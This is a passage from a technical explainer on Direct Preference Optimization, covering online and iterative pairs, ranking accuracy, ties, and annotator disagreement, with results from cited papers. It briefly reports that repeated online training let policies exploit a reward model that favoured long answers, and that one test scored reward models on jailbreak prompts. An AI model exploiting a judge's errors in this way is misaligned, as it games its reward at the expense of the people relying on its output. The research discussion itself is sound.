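- When the shortest responses were best, the model had to move toward text it rarely wrote, and more frequent sampling led to faster learning and better results.

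- When responses of average length were best, the model already wrote such responses often, and the sampling frequency made almost no difference.

- When the shortest responses were best and most of the preference data had also been cut to unusually short lengths, frequent sampling helped even more.

These tests used PPO and two other methods that learn from a reward model, so they apply to DPO only indirectly. But they may explain why studies of fixed data disagree. A small adjustment to what a model already does needs little fresh data, while a new kind of behaviour may need a lot.

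### Do off-policy pairs make the gradient vanish?

Off-policy pairs are weak, on one explanation, because they provide no training signal. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make this case in *P²-DPO*, which presents a method for reducing errors in models that read images. They argue that if the reference model gives a chosen response almost no probability, the denominator of its log-ratio approaches zero. The implicit reward then goes to infinity, the weight σ(−margin) goes to zero, and the pair stops contributing to training.

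This argument holds the policy's probability fixed while the reference probability shrinks. In practice, the policy and the reference model are identical when training begins, so both probabilities are equally small. Every log-ratio is then zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5, no matter how unlikely its responses are. The push on an unlikely token's score is also stronger than on a likely one's, because the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − q, where q is the token's probability.

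However, off-policy pairs can lose their weight too early. The loss depends on how much the probabilities change relative to the reference model, and a very unlikely response can become many times more likely while remaining very unlikely. Suppose a chosen response of 50 tokens has a reference log-probability of −200, or about 1.8% per token. If training raises the log-probability to −150 while that of the rejected response stays the same, then with β = 0.1 the margin is 5 and the weight falls to 0.007. The model still gives each token a probability of only about 5%, so it will practically never write the response.

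Zhang, Li and colleagues have the model write both responses itself, one with an enhanced view of the image and one with a degraded view. Their method did better than strong baselines trained on human feedback. This result supports their choice of data but isn't evidence that the gradient vanishes.

### Generating pairs during training

Iterative DPO deals with both source mismatch and drift by replacing the dataset as the model changes. A typical round has four steps:

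1. The current model writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model, an AI judge or an automatic check scores them.
3. The developer pairs a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one and trains on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.
4. The trained model writes the responses for the next round.

In online DPO, a round lasts only one update. Semi-online DPO lies between the two, and its new responses come from a copy of the model that the developer refreshes every few updates.

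The developer must also decide whether to update the reference model. If it stays fixed, the ideal policy stays the same from round to round. If each trained model becomes the next reference model, the changes compound. At the optimum, one round multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/β), before rescaling, and four rounds with the same rewards multiply it by e^(4r/β). Four rounds at β = 0.1 therefore allow as much movement as one round at β = 0.025.

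*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses online DPO with a fixed reference model. If the first batch of pairs is large enough, training moves the policy closer to the ideal one. The new policy is more likely to write the responses that matter for the remaining errors, so the next batch is more informative. The error shrinks by a constant factor in each round.

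If all the pairs come from the starting model, any method provably needs a number of pairs at least proportional to C/ε² to bring the error down to ε, where C measures how poorly the starting model covers the ideal policy. Online DPO needs a number proportional to C × log(1/ε). For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 × C pairs from the starting model compared with 4.6 × C for online DPO.

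The first batch still has to be roughly as large as C, which can be enormous for a poor starting model. The proof also assumes that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and that the policy has a simple form that can represent the ideal policy. Under these assumptions, Kim, Yun and colleagues found that two rounds are enough if the developer selects pairs that vary along every feature the policy uses.

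Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured the benefit with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In their offline runs, the starting model wrote all the responses before training, so there was no source mismatch and the comparison isolates drift. They used maths problems whose answers a program could check, and chat prompts whose responses a reward model judged. They also tested GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Math500 is a set of maths problems, and Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval 2, has an AI judge compare chat answers.

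| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 | unstable | unstable |
| Semi-online DPO, refresh every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, refresh every 5 updates | not tested | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

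Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain on Math500 and less than half on the chat benchmarks. Online DPO was about as good as GRPO. The responses could be slightly out of date, and on maths, refreshing them every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update. This agrees with what Tang and colleagues found when they shuffled the data slightly.

The fresh pairs also prevented much of the fall in the likelihood of chosen responses. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no substantial fall on the maths problems, and adding an SFT term to the loss did not help.

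The main drawback is the computation needed to write and score the responses. Lanchantin and colleagues used eight high-end GPUs to generate responses alongside 32 for training. Semi-online training makes this easier to organise, because the model can write all the responses for the next interval in parallel. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues reduced the total computation by a factor of three by choosing prompts before generating any responses. They used the current model's own probabilities to estimate which prompts would give pairs with a large gradient. Results on Llama-3-8B and two Qwen3 models were as good as when training on all the prompts.

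Online DPO can also be unstable. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw training suddenly diverge, though changing an optimiser setting reduced this problem. On maths problems, responses were more likely to become extremely short when the reference model was kept fixed. The model's choice of next token also became much less varied during online training, and attempts to prevent this had little success.

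Fresh responses don't correct a judge's errors, and repeated training gives the policy more chances to exploit them. The reward model for chat gave higher scores to long answers, so responses grew longer during online training. To limit the effect, Lanchantin and colleagues used a length-corrected score to choose the final version of each model. Online training on chat prompts alone also lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. When the same run included both chat and maths prompts, the score rose to 57.3, nearly as high as with maths alone.

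## Can DPO learn a slight preference?

DPO can learn a slight preference if the same difference between responses recurs in many pairs, but it can't learn from a single label how slight that preference is. Liu and colleagues say a key limitation of DPO is that it can't account for how distinguishable two responses are. This criticism combines two problems that need separate treatment: preferences that are close to even, and pairs that judges find easy but a model fails to rank correctly.

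### What a single label can show

Suppose 55% of judges prefer the better response in one pair and 95% prefer it in another. With one judgement per pair, the dataset records both pairs the same way, as one chosen and one rejected response. At DPO's ideal optimum, the margins would be 0.20 and 2.94, but a model that memorises single labels increases both without limit. For the first pair, there is a 45% chance that the model learns to favour the worse response.

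Repeated judgements would reveal the difference, but slowly. With n judgements, the standard error of the observed share is about 0.5/√n, so it takes 400 judgements to put a 55% share two standard errors from an even split, compared with about five for a 95% share.

The 400 judgements can each concern a different pair. Suppose one explanation in each pair includes an example and the other doesn't, and judges prefer the one with the example 55% of the time. If the model treats these pairs alike, training settles at the correct margin of 0.2, where the 220 labels in favour of the example and the 180 against it have the same total weight.

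However, learning a slight preference reduces DPO's loss very little. Predicting an even split for a 55–45 preference raises the average loss by only 0.005, compared with 0.49 for a 95–5 preference. Learning the clear preference therefore reduces the loss by about a hundred times as much.

Close pairs can still be the most informative ones to label. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information one judgement gives about the difference in reward is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one response is preferred to the other. This is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.05 for a 95–5 split. A close pair can also isolate a single feature if the responses are otherwise alike, though training with DPO on such similar responses can make the chosen one less likely.

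### Differences that judges can't detect

Some differences are too small for judges to notice individually, but they add up. Under the Bradley–Terry model, for any three responses A, B and C, the log-odds of A over B plus the log-odds of B over C must equal the log-odds of A over C. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) showed that when real preferences break this rule, a larger model can't remove the resulting error.

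For example, suppose judges split evenly between A and B and between B and C, but 80% prefer A to C because the combined difference is noticeable. No set of rewards can reproduce all three results. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit predicts 60% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 70% for A over C. The model recovers the order A, B, C, which judges couldn't fully see, but gets the strength of each preference wrong. An RLHF reward model that uses the same formula has the same problem.

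### Ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy is a stricter test than a positive margin. It is the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, whereas a positive margin shows only that the chosen response has become more likely relative to the rejected one since training began. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the preference-tuned models tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common datasets. These models included Zephyr 7B, trained with DPO, and Llama 2 7B Chat, trained with RLHF.

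Much of this is due to the reference model. Suppose it gives the rejected response a log-probability 20 nats (natural-log units) higher than the chosen one. A difference of 0.1 nats per token over 200 tokens can produce this gap. So can a chosen response that is 40 tokens longer, if each extra token lowers its log-probability by 0.5 nats. With β = 0.1, training proceeds as follows.

| Margin | Loss | Weight of the pair | Lead of the rejected response |
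|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 20 nats |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 10 nats |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | none |

The pair's loss falls by more than four fifths before the model ranks the preferred response above the rejected one, and by then the pair has lost most of its weight in the gradient. In general, Chen, Malladi and colleagues proved that if the reference model favors the rejected response by c nats, that lead disappears only when the pair's loss has fallen to −log σ(βc).

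In "Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings", Chen et al. (2024) trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and tracked how the models ranked pairs from the training set. In the Pythia run that they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs by the point of lowest validation loss. It mostly widened the margins of pairs that were already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. Many HH-RLHF labels are probably wrong, so some of the pairs counted as wrongly ordered should not have changed order.

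### Does a wrong ranking matter?

Chen, Malladi and colleagues also calculated how well a perfectly trained model would rank the pairs, using the formula for DPO's ideal odds and the share of raters who preferred each response. On the AlpacaFarm validation set, Zephyr's length-corrected ranking accuracy was 54%, while the ideal was 98% at the median value of beta. Imperfect training therefore accounts for a large gap on that dataset.

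For slight preferences, though, the objective can require a wrong order. With β = 0.1, a 55–45 preference shifts the ideal policy's log-odds by only 2 nats, and a 60–40 preference shifts them by 4. If the reference model favors the rejected response by 20 nats, the ideal policy reverses that order only if more than 88% of judges prefer the chosen response. The same is true of RLHF.

Wills and colleagues propose contextual preference accuracy, a measure closer to what the DPO loss rewards. It is the share of judgements for which the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's is higher under the policy than under the reference model. If the average loss is within 0.02 of the lowest possible value, this accuracy is within 20 percentage points of its maximum. A model can do well on this measure and still have low ranking accuracy.

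Neither measure guarantees good output, since both responses may lose probability and the model may write something else. Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested whether ranking accuracy tracks output quality by having GPT-4 judge 500 responses from Pythia 2.8B at different stages of training. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the model's parameters moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. They suggest that pushing the margin too far damages the writing ability the model gained in pretraining, and they don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

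### Two opposite remedies

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, tried to correct more of the wrong rankings. They call a pair's early loss of weight "premature satisfaction". A better reference model helps only partly. A version of Llama 3 8B that had already been through preference training still started with about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs in the wrong order.

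Hybrid-DPO ignores the reference model's preference whenever it favours the rejected response. (It is abbreviated to HyPO, but is unrelated to the HyPO of Song and colleagues.) In the 20-nat example, the pair then starts with a weight of 0.88 instead of 0.50, and its weight is still 0.50 when the model being trained starts to favour the chosen response. With identical training settings, ranking accuracy on held-out pairs was 60.4%, up from 55.9% under DPO, and Hybrid-DPO won 55.9% of direct comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.

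The paper's headline gains also depend on a stronger reference model and a fixed extra margin. In tests with Llama 3 models, the full method scored 8.9 points above DPO on average, compared with 4.7 without these additions. Yuan and colleagues warn that their method may amplify label noise, because when the reference model's preference differs from the label, the label is sometimes wrong.

*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu et al., 2025) took the opposite approach and reduced the weight of pairs that the implicit rewards rank wrongly, multiplying each pair's loss by σ(margin)^0.05. On AlpacaEval 2, this raised the length-corrected win rate from 48.2% to 54.7% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 20.6% to 22.5% for Mistral 7B. A version that gave wrongly ranked pairs more weight did worse than DPO.

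At the setting Liu, Yu and colleagues used, FocalPO's formula gives the most weight to pairs with margins of about −2.2, although they describe it as giving the most weight to pairs with margins near zero. FocalPO therefore still favours moderately misranked pairs over correctly ranked ones, and mainly reduces the influence of extreme cases.

The two results conflict less than they seem, because they use "wrongly ranked" in different senses. Yuan and colleagues compare raw probabilities, which can be in the wrong order before training begins. FocalPO uses the margin, which starts at zero for every pair and becomes negative only if training moves the pair against its label. A pair that keeps moving that way may well have a bad label.

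### Pairs that are too difficult for the model

A preference can be clear to a judge but too difficult for a particular model to learn. To measure difficulty, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split a dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on one half and recorded its loss on each pair in the other. They repeated this with three random splits and averaged the losses. Models learned the pairs in a similar order across runs with different training data, which suggests that difficulty is a stable property of a pair.

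Gao and colleagues then trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on only the easier pairs. This worked better than using all the data, both on UltraFeedback and on a smaller, cleaner dataset of about 7,000 pairs. Including the difficult half of UltraFeedback lowered the win rate by 9.4% on average. Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. For Qwen 2.5 models trained on the smaller dataset, the best share of the data to keep was 64% with 3 billion parameters, 71% with 7 billion and 81% with 14 billion.

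These difficult pairs are not just pairs of similar quality. Gao and colleagues found that the gaps in GPT-4's ratings and in reward model scores overlapped heavily across easy, medium and difficult pairs. The loss also suggests that the difficult pairs are not close calls. If a model favours neither response, the margin is near zero and the loss is near 0.69. A higher loss means that the model has learned to favour the response that the judge rejected.

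Wrong labels are one possible reason. Gao and colleagues argue that they aren't the main cause, because reversing the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs didn't help. That test rules out only that most of those labels were wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversing every label would make 70% wrong. Their examples include the three most difficult pairs, two of which they judged to be mislabelled. Pairs of medium difficulty had correct labels but required skills such as long addition or translation from Japanese to Filipino.

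Removing difficult pairs can remove useful skills. Mistral 7B's score on GSM8K maths problems was 40.7% after SFT, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after DPO on the easier half of UltraFeedback. Keeping the easiest 60% of pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to answers in the wrong format. The other three models showed no comparable fall relative to SFT.

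### Recording the strength of a preference

Annotators can often say how strong a preference is. For Llama 2, they chose between four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure", but ordinary DPO discards this information. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, put it into the loss by subtracting an offset that grows with the difference in quality:

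ODPO loss = −log σ(margin − offset)

With an offset of 2, a pair's weight starts at 0.88 and falls to 0.50 when its margin reaches 2. A strong preference therefore has more influence than a slight one. But a slight preference with an offset of zero has the ordinary DPO loss, so a single label still pushes its margin up without limit. Soft labels, like those in Ministral 3, limit the margin.

Amini and colleagues compared ODPO with DPO on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to supply the scores. With 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, ODPO produced all of the runs with the best trade-offs between reward and KL divergence, and with 7,500 pairs it produced 66% of them. On Reddit summaries, with offsets based on human quality ratings, ODPO also had a higher average win rate than DPO.

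Other methods choose the offset differently. SimPO, which has no reference model, uses one target margin for every pair. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) shows that SimPO and ODPO fit the same general formula, and introduces γ-PO, which adjusts the target margin for each pair. γ-PO did about as well as DPO in the tests that Cho, Ahn and Yun ran for PLC-DPO, a method that treats some pairs as ties. With Qwen2.5-7B, γ-PO's win rates over DPO ranged from 46.0% to 52.5% on seven test sets.

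### Training on ties

Developers commonly discard ties. Llama 3's developers, for example, dropped pairs with similar responses before DPO. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested whether such pairs could be useful. They replaced the Bradley–Terry model with two older models that give ties a probability of their own. In one of them, which Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold a:

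P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − a)

P(B over A) = σ(r(B) − r(A) − a)

The remaining probability goes to a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues set a to log 3, so two equally good responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. If the reward margin is 2, the better response wins 71% of the time and ties 25% of the time. Training raises the margin on pairs with a winner, as in DPO, and moves it toward zero on tied pairs.

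For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. The table shows how well models trained with β = 0.1 distinguished clear pairs from tied pairs in new Chinese–English data, using Rao and Kupper's formula.

| Training | Clear pairs identified | Tied pairs identified | Standard deviation of margins on tied pairs |
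|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper version, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

A model trained with DPO only on pairs with a clear winner also predicted a nearly certain winner for most tied pairs, so discarding ties leaves the model overconfident about them. Adding ties to ordinary DPO training, with the slightly better translation as the chosen response, reduced the overconfidence but also lowered performance on two translation tasks and on Reddit summaries.

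The two versions that model ties avoided this loss. They performed about as well as DPO trained only on clear pairs and stayed closer to the reference model, as measured by KL divergence. A developer who cares only about output quality would therefore have lost little by discarding the ties.

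## What does DPO learn when people disagree?

When judges split evenly between two responses, they may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer the first and half the second. The labels look the same in both cases, and DPO fits a single reward for everyone. Where a majority prefers one response, the trained policy follows the majority, often almost completely. Where majorities contradict each other, the result depends on the reference model and on which comparisons are most common in the dataset. RLHF with one reward model has the same problems because it fits the same kind of reward to the same labels.

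### A 60–40 split

Suppose 60% of judges prefer response A to response B, and the reference model generates the two equally often. The odds formula given earlier implies that DPO's ideal policy generates A 60% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.1.

Whether that is a good result depends on the reason for the split. If every judge slightly prefers A and picks it 60% of the time, a policy that nearly always writes A suits everyone. But if 60% of people always want A and 40% always want B, the second group gets its preferred response less than 2% of the time. A policy that writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time isn't clearly better, because it gives people what they want only 52% of the time on average, compared with about 60% for the policy that nearly always writes A.

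On contested prompts, the choice of judges can decide the answer. With β = 0.1, the policy writes A 88% of the time if 55% of the judges prefer A, but only 12% of the time if 45% do. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) raises the same problem for RLHF and proves that a single reward can't align a model with sufficiently diverse preferences.

### Differences that the data don't record

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the model, including who the judge is, which instructions they followed and what they were trying to achieve. Labels that conflict because of hidden context may each be right for the person who gave them.

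Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users choose the answer without it and the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, DPO with β = 0.1 reduces the odds of mentioning the grant to about one in a million. Yet mentioning it would raise average welfare by 1.2 points if the information benefits each low-income student by 10 points and annoys everyone else by 1 point.

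Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats a randomly drawn alternative. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) showed that DPO's log-ratios follow the same order. At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. So if all responses face the same mix of opponents, a response that wins more often gets a higher reward.

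Shirali and colleagues use an example to show how what DPO learns differs from average reward. Three equally common types of reader assign these rewards to summaries. The last three rows follow from the Bradley–Terry formula, assuming a uniform reference model.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who want long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Readers who want short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
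| Readers who mildly prefer medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Comparisons won against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| DPO's ideal policy, β = 0.1 | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| Best policy for average reward, β = 0.1 | 49% | 2% | 49% |

Medium summaries rank first although no group feels strongly about them. Tripling the strength of a preference from 1 point to 3 raises a reader's chance of picking the favourite only from 73% to 95%, so strong feelings have little extra effect on the result. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same bias, in which standard fitting gives weak preferences too much influence relative to strong ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving strong preferences more influence is also risky, because the people with the most extreme preferences may want something dangerous.

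Borda count also rewards tactical voting, because an annotator who wants A to beat its closest rival can lower the rival's score by choosing weak responses over it.

### Majorities that form a cycle

Suppose a third of judges rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the dataset contains each comparison equally often, every response wins half of its comparisons. The best Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives all three the same reward, so DPO's ideal policy is the reference model.

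This result depends on the dataset having the same number of comparisons for each pair. If people's preferences stay the same but the dataset has twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, A's reward is 0.27 higher than B's, and C's is halfway between. With a uniform reference model and β = 0.1, the policy then generates A 75% of the time, C 20% and B 5%.

Even without a cycle, the order of the responses can depend on how the alternatives are sampled. Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards that different political groups assigned to the answers in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Sampling the alternatives differently could change the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top answer on 136. These figures come from calculations on estimated rewards, not from trained language models, but they suggest that the problem also occurs outside artificial examples.

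Wills and colleagues use the triangle-curl to measure how far preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model. If the model holds, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero. In the cycle above, they add up to 3 × log 2, or 2.08. The triangle-curl is the average square of this sum over randomly drawn triples, and it is zero only if a single set of rewards can reproduce all the preferences.

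They then bound the gap between the lowest DPO loss a class of models can reach and the lowest loss possible without the restriction to single rewards:

gap ≤ (error in representing the best-fitting rewards)/8 + triangle-curl/24

The first term shrinks as the network grows, as one would expect of an error due to limited model capacity. The second depends only on the preferences. In the cycle, with responses drawn independently and uniformly, the triangle-curl is 0.96, the bound is 0.040, and the actual gap is 0.038.

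Wills and colleagues find the best-fitting rewards for the first term by averaging each response's log-odds against a random alternative. In the cycle, each response has log-odds of 0.69 against one alternative and -0.69 against the other, so all three averages are zero. A larger network can only match these zeros more closely.

Wills and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the error, proportional to the triangle-curl. Unlike the upper bound, it shows that some error must remain, but it requires preference probabilities that stay away from 0 and 1 and scores clipped to a fixed range, and ordinary DPO doesn't clip its scores. In the three-response cycle, the error remains even without clipping, because no choice of rewards gives a lower loss than a three-way tie.

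The 0.038 gap in loss corresponds to a sizeable drop in accuracy, though it looks small next to the initial loss of 0.69. A predictor that could treat each pair separately would match 67% of judgements between different responses. The ranking A, B, C would match 56%, and DPO's tied rewards match 50%.

### Policies that no rival beats

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the single reward with a model trained to predict which of two responses people will prefer. It then searches for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This policy is a Nash equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each submit a response and the preferred response wins.

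In the cycle, without a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model, the Nash policy writes A, B and C a third of the time each, and a rival gains nothing by favouring any one of them. DPO with equal counts instead keeps the reference model's proportions. If those are 80% A, 10% B and 10% C, a rival that always writes C wins 62% of comparisons against it. A KL penalty would leave the Nash policy somewhere between equal thirds and the reference model's proportions.

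Nash learning doesn't help the minority in the 60–40 example, though. Without the penalty, its solution is to write A every time, because any policy that sometimes writes B loses to one that never does. Nash learning also leaves out the Pell Grant.

### How much average satisfaction is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how far a policy trained on comparisons can fall short of the policy that makes people happiest on average. Each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each response, and follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities:

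P(user prefers A to B) = σ(k × (utility of A − utility of B))

A larger k means more consistent choices. (Gölz and colleagues write k as β, but it is unrelated to DPO's beta.) A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that people may get, on average, half the satisfaction they could have had.

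Some loss is unavoidable if each user gives only one comparison. Suppose that k = 5 and that 11% of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from every other response. The remaining 89% get 0 from A and 0.05 from every other response. The first group almost always votes for A, and the second votes against it 56% of the time, so A ties with every other response. A's average utility is 0.11, compared with 0.04 for the others. The votes split evenly between every pair of responses, so no method can tell from the data which response is A.

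The table gives the bounds for large k. DPO and RLHF share a row because they are equivalent in this analysis, which assumes that the policy can take any form.

| Method | Free to move any distance | Limited KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per user | about k/2 | about k/2 |
| Nash learning | about k/2 | about k/2 |
| DPO and RLHF | at least about k, at most of order k² | can grow exponentially with k |

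The exponential case arises when the reference model rarely writes the responses that dominate the data. Suppose k = 5 and almost every comparison involves a popular response C, which the reference model hardly ever writes. For 97% of users, C has a utility of 1, A has 0.2 and B has 0. The other 3% like only B. A and B both usually lose to C, but B loses slightly less often because of its few supporters, so it gets the higher reward. The policy can't move far enough from the reference model to write C often, and it favors B over A. Yet 71% of users would prefer A to B in a direct comparison, and A's average utility is 6.5 times B's. With k = 10 and a suitably smaller minority, A's average utility is about 500 times B's.

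If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion can be unbounded. Gölz and colleagues give no example of exponential distortion for pairs drawn from the reference model, but they leave open how large the distortion can get in that case. Drawing pairs from the reference model may therefore help with disagreement as well as with source mismatch.

These are worst cases, and the losses are small when choices are noisy. With k = 1, distortion is at most 1.08 for Nash learning and 1.17 for DPO without a KL limit.

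### Separate policies for separate groups

A policy that ignores which group a user belongs to can't give opposed groups what each wants. If the user's group is known, the policy can be conditioned on it and answer each group differently. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) proved that one group-conditioned policy can match Nash learning's best possible bound within every group simultaneously, even if groups overlap. Each user still needs to supply only one comparison.

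The first test of the method used ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people, who fell into six overlapping groups based on features such as age and coffee expertise. In the second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" in each role. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-off group.

| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
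| Group-conditioned policy | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm, one policy for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, choosing at random left the worst-off group better off than either policy trained for the whole population. Those two policies raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups. The experiments involved choosing among a handful of fixed options, with no language model trained and no DPO baseline, so they show the harm from using a single policy more clearly than the harm from DPO.

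Most preference datasets don't record which group each annotator belongs to. Shirali and colleagues proved that the ranking by average reward can't be learned from anonymous labels, however many there are. Linking even two labels from the same person helps, because developers can then estimate how much reward differences vary between people and correct the DPO loss for that variation. In a small simulation, this correction moved the policy toward the responses with the highest average reward.

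If every type of user labels every pair, DPO can in principle learn the average reward exactly by training only on unanimous verdicts. The odds that a unanimous verdict favours A over B are the product of each type's odds of preferring A, so the logarithm of those odds is the sum of the types' reward differences. In the summary example, unanimous verdicts correctly favour long over medium, by 2.7 to 1, but the three types agree on that comparison only 9% of the time. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, any direct loss of this kind that is guaranteed to find the right policy must discard all the disagreements.

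The unanimous version was tested on Llama-3-8B, using HH-RLHF prompts and three simulated user types that differed in how much they liked long responses. With this version, DPO's ranking of test pairs agreed with the average reward 71.7% of the time, up from 67.4% with anonymous labels. A separate reward model reached 89.6% even with anonymous labels, so disagreement explains only a small part of DPO's errors in this test.

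EM-DPO tries to infer annotator types from the labels by alternating between estimating each annotator's type and training a policy for each type. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) that binary comparisons aren't enough for this and that annotators should judge three responses together. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likens the resulting policies to a committee of models, which still needs a rule for choosing which model answers a given user. According to Liu and colleagues, a companion method, MinMax-DPO, produces one policy that minimises the largest regret of any group.

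Separate policies aren't always desirable either. Shirali and colleagues note that a shared standard may matter more than individual taste on questions of truth or safety.

### Training for the worst-off group

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replace the average DPO loss with the loss of whichever group currently has the highest. In practice, each group has a weight that grows with its accumulated loss, so training concentrates on the groups that the model serves worst. (They abbreviate the method to GRPO, but it is unrelated to the reinforcement learning method of that name.)

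The method adds the user's group to the prompt, so the policy can answer groups differently. Without the group label, two groups with exactly opposite preferences would have equal losses only at a margin of zero, so the policy that minimizes the worst group's loss would be the reference model. The 60% majority would then have no more influence than the 40% minority, and neither would get what it wanted.

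In simulations with two groups, the method gave the worst-off group lower loss and reward error than DPO did. Ramesh and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using the most popular answer in each country as the chosen response. Loss and accuracy improved for the worst-off country, but this test used IPO's squared loss instead of DPO's loss. Ramesh and colleagues expect little benefit when groups are of similar size and difficulty, and warn that average performance may get worse.

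### Combining conflicting aims

Disagreement can also come from combining labels collected for different purposes. Half of the HH-RLHF labels mark the more helpful response and half mark the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. They also tried a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of possible rewards for each response instead of a single number.

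| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Identifies the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distributional, average reward | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distributional, pessimistic reward | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pessimistic version scores each response at the first percentile of its predicted range. A response that is helpful but harmful has a wide range, so it gets a low score. This method doesn't require data on which aim each label served.

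When the dataset does record the aim, multi-objective DPO (MODPO) can combine them with explicit weights. Suppose helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w. MODPO treats the implicit reward as the weighted total, takes the safety part from a separate reward model, and fits what remains to the helpfulness labels:

loss = −log σ([margin − (1 − w) × safety difference] / w)

The safety difference is the chosen response's safety reward minus the rejected one's. If w = 0.5 and the more helpful response scores 4 points lower on safety, σ of the negated bracket starts at 0.02 instead of DPO's 0.5, so the pair has little influence. If the more helpful response scores 4 points higher, the value starts at 0.98. The developer has to train an extra reward model and choose w, and each new value of w requires another training run.

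## How sensitive is DPO to beta?

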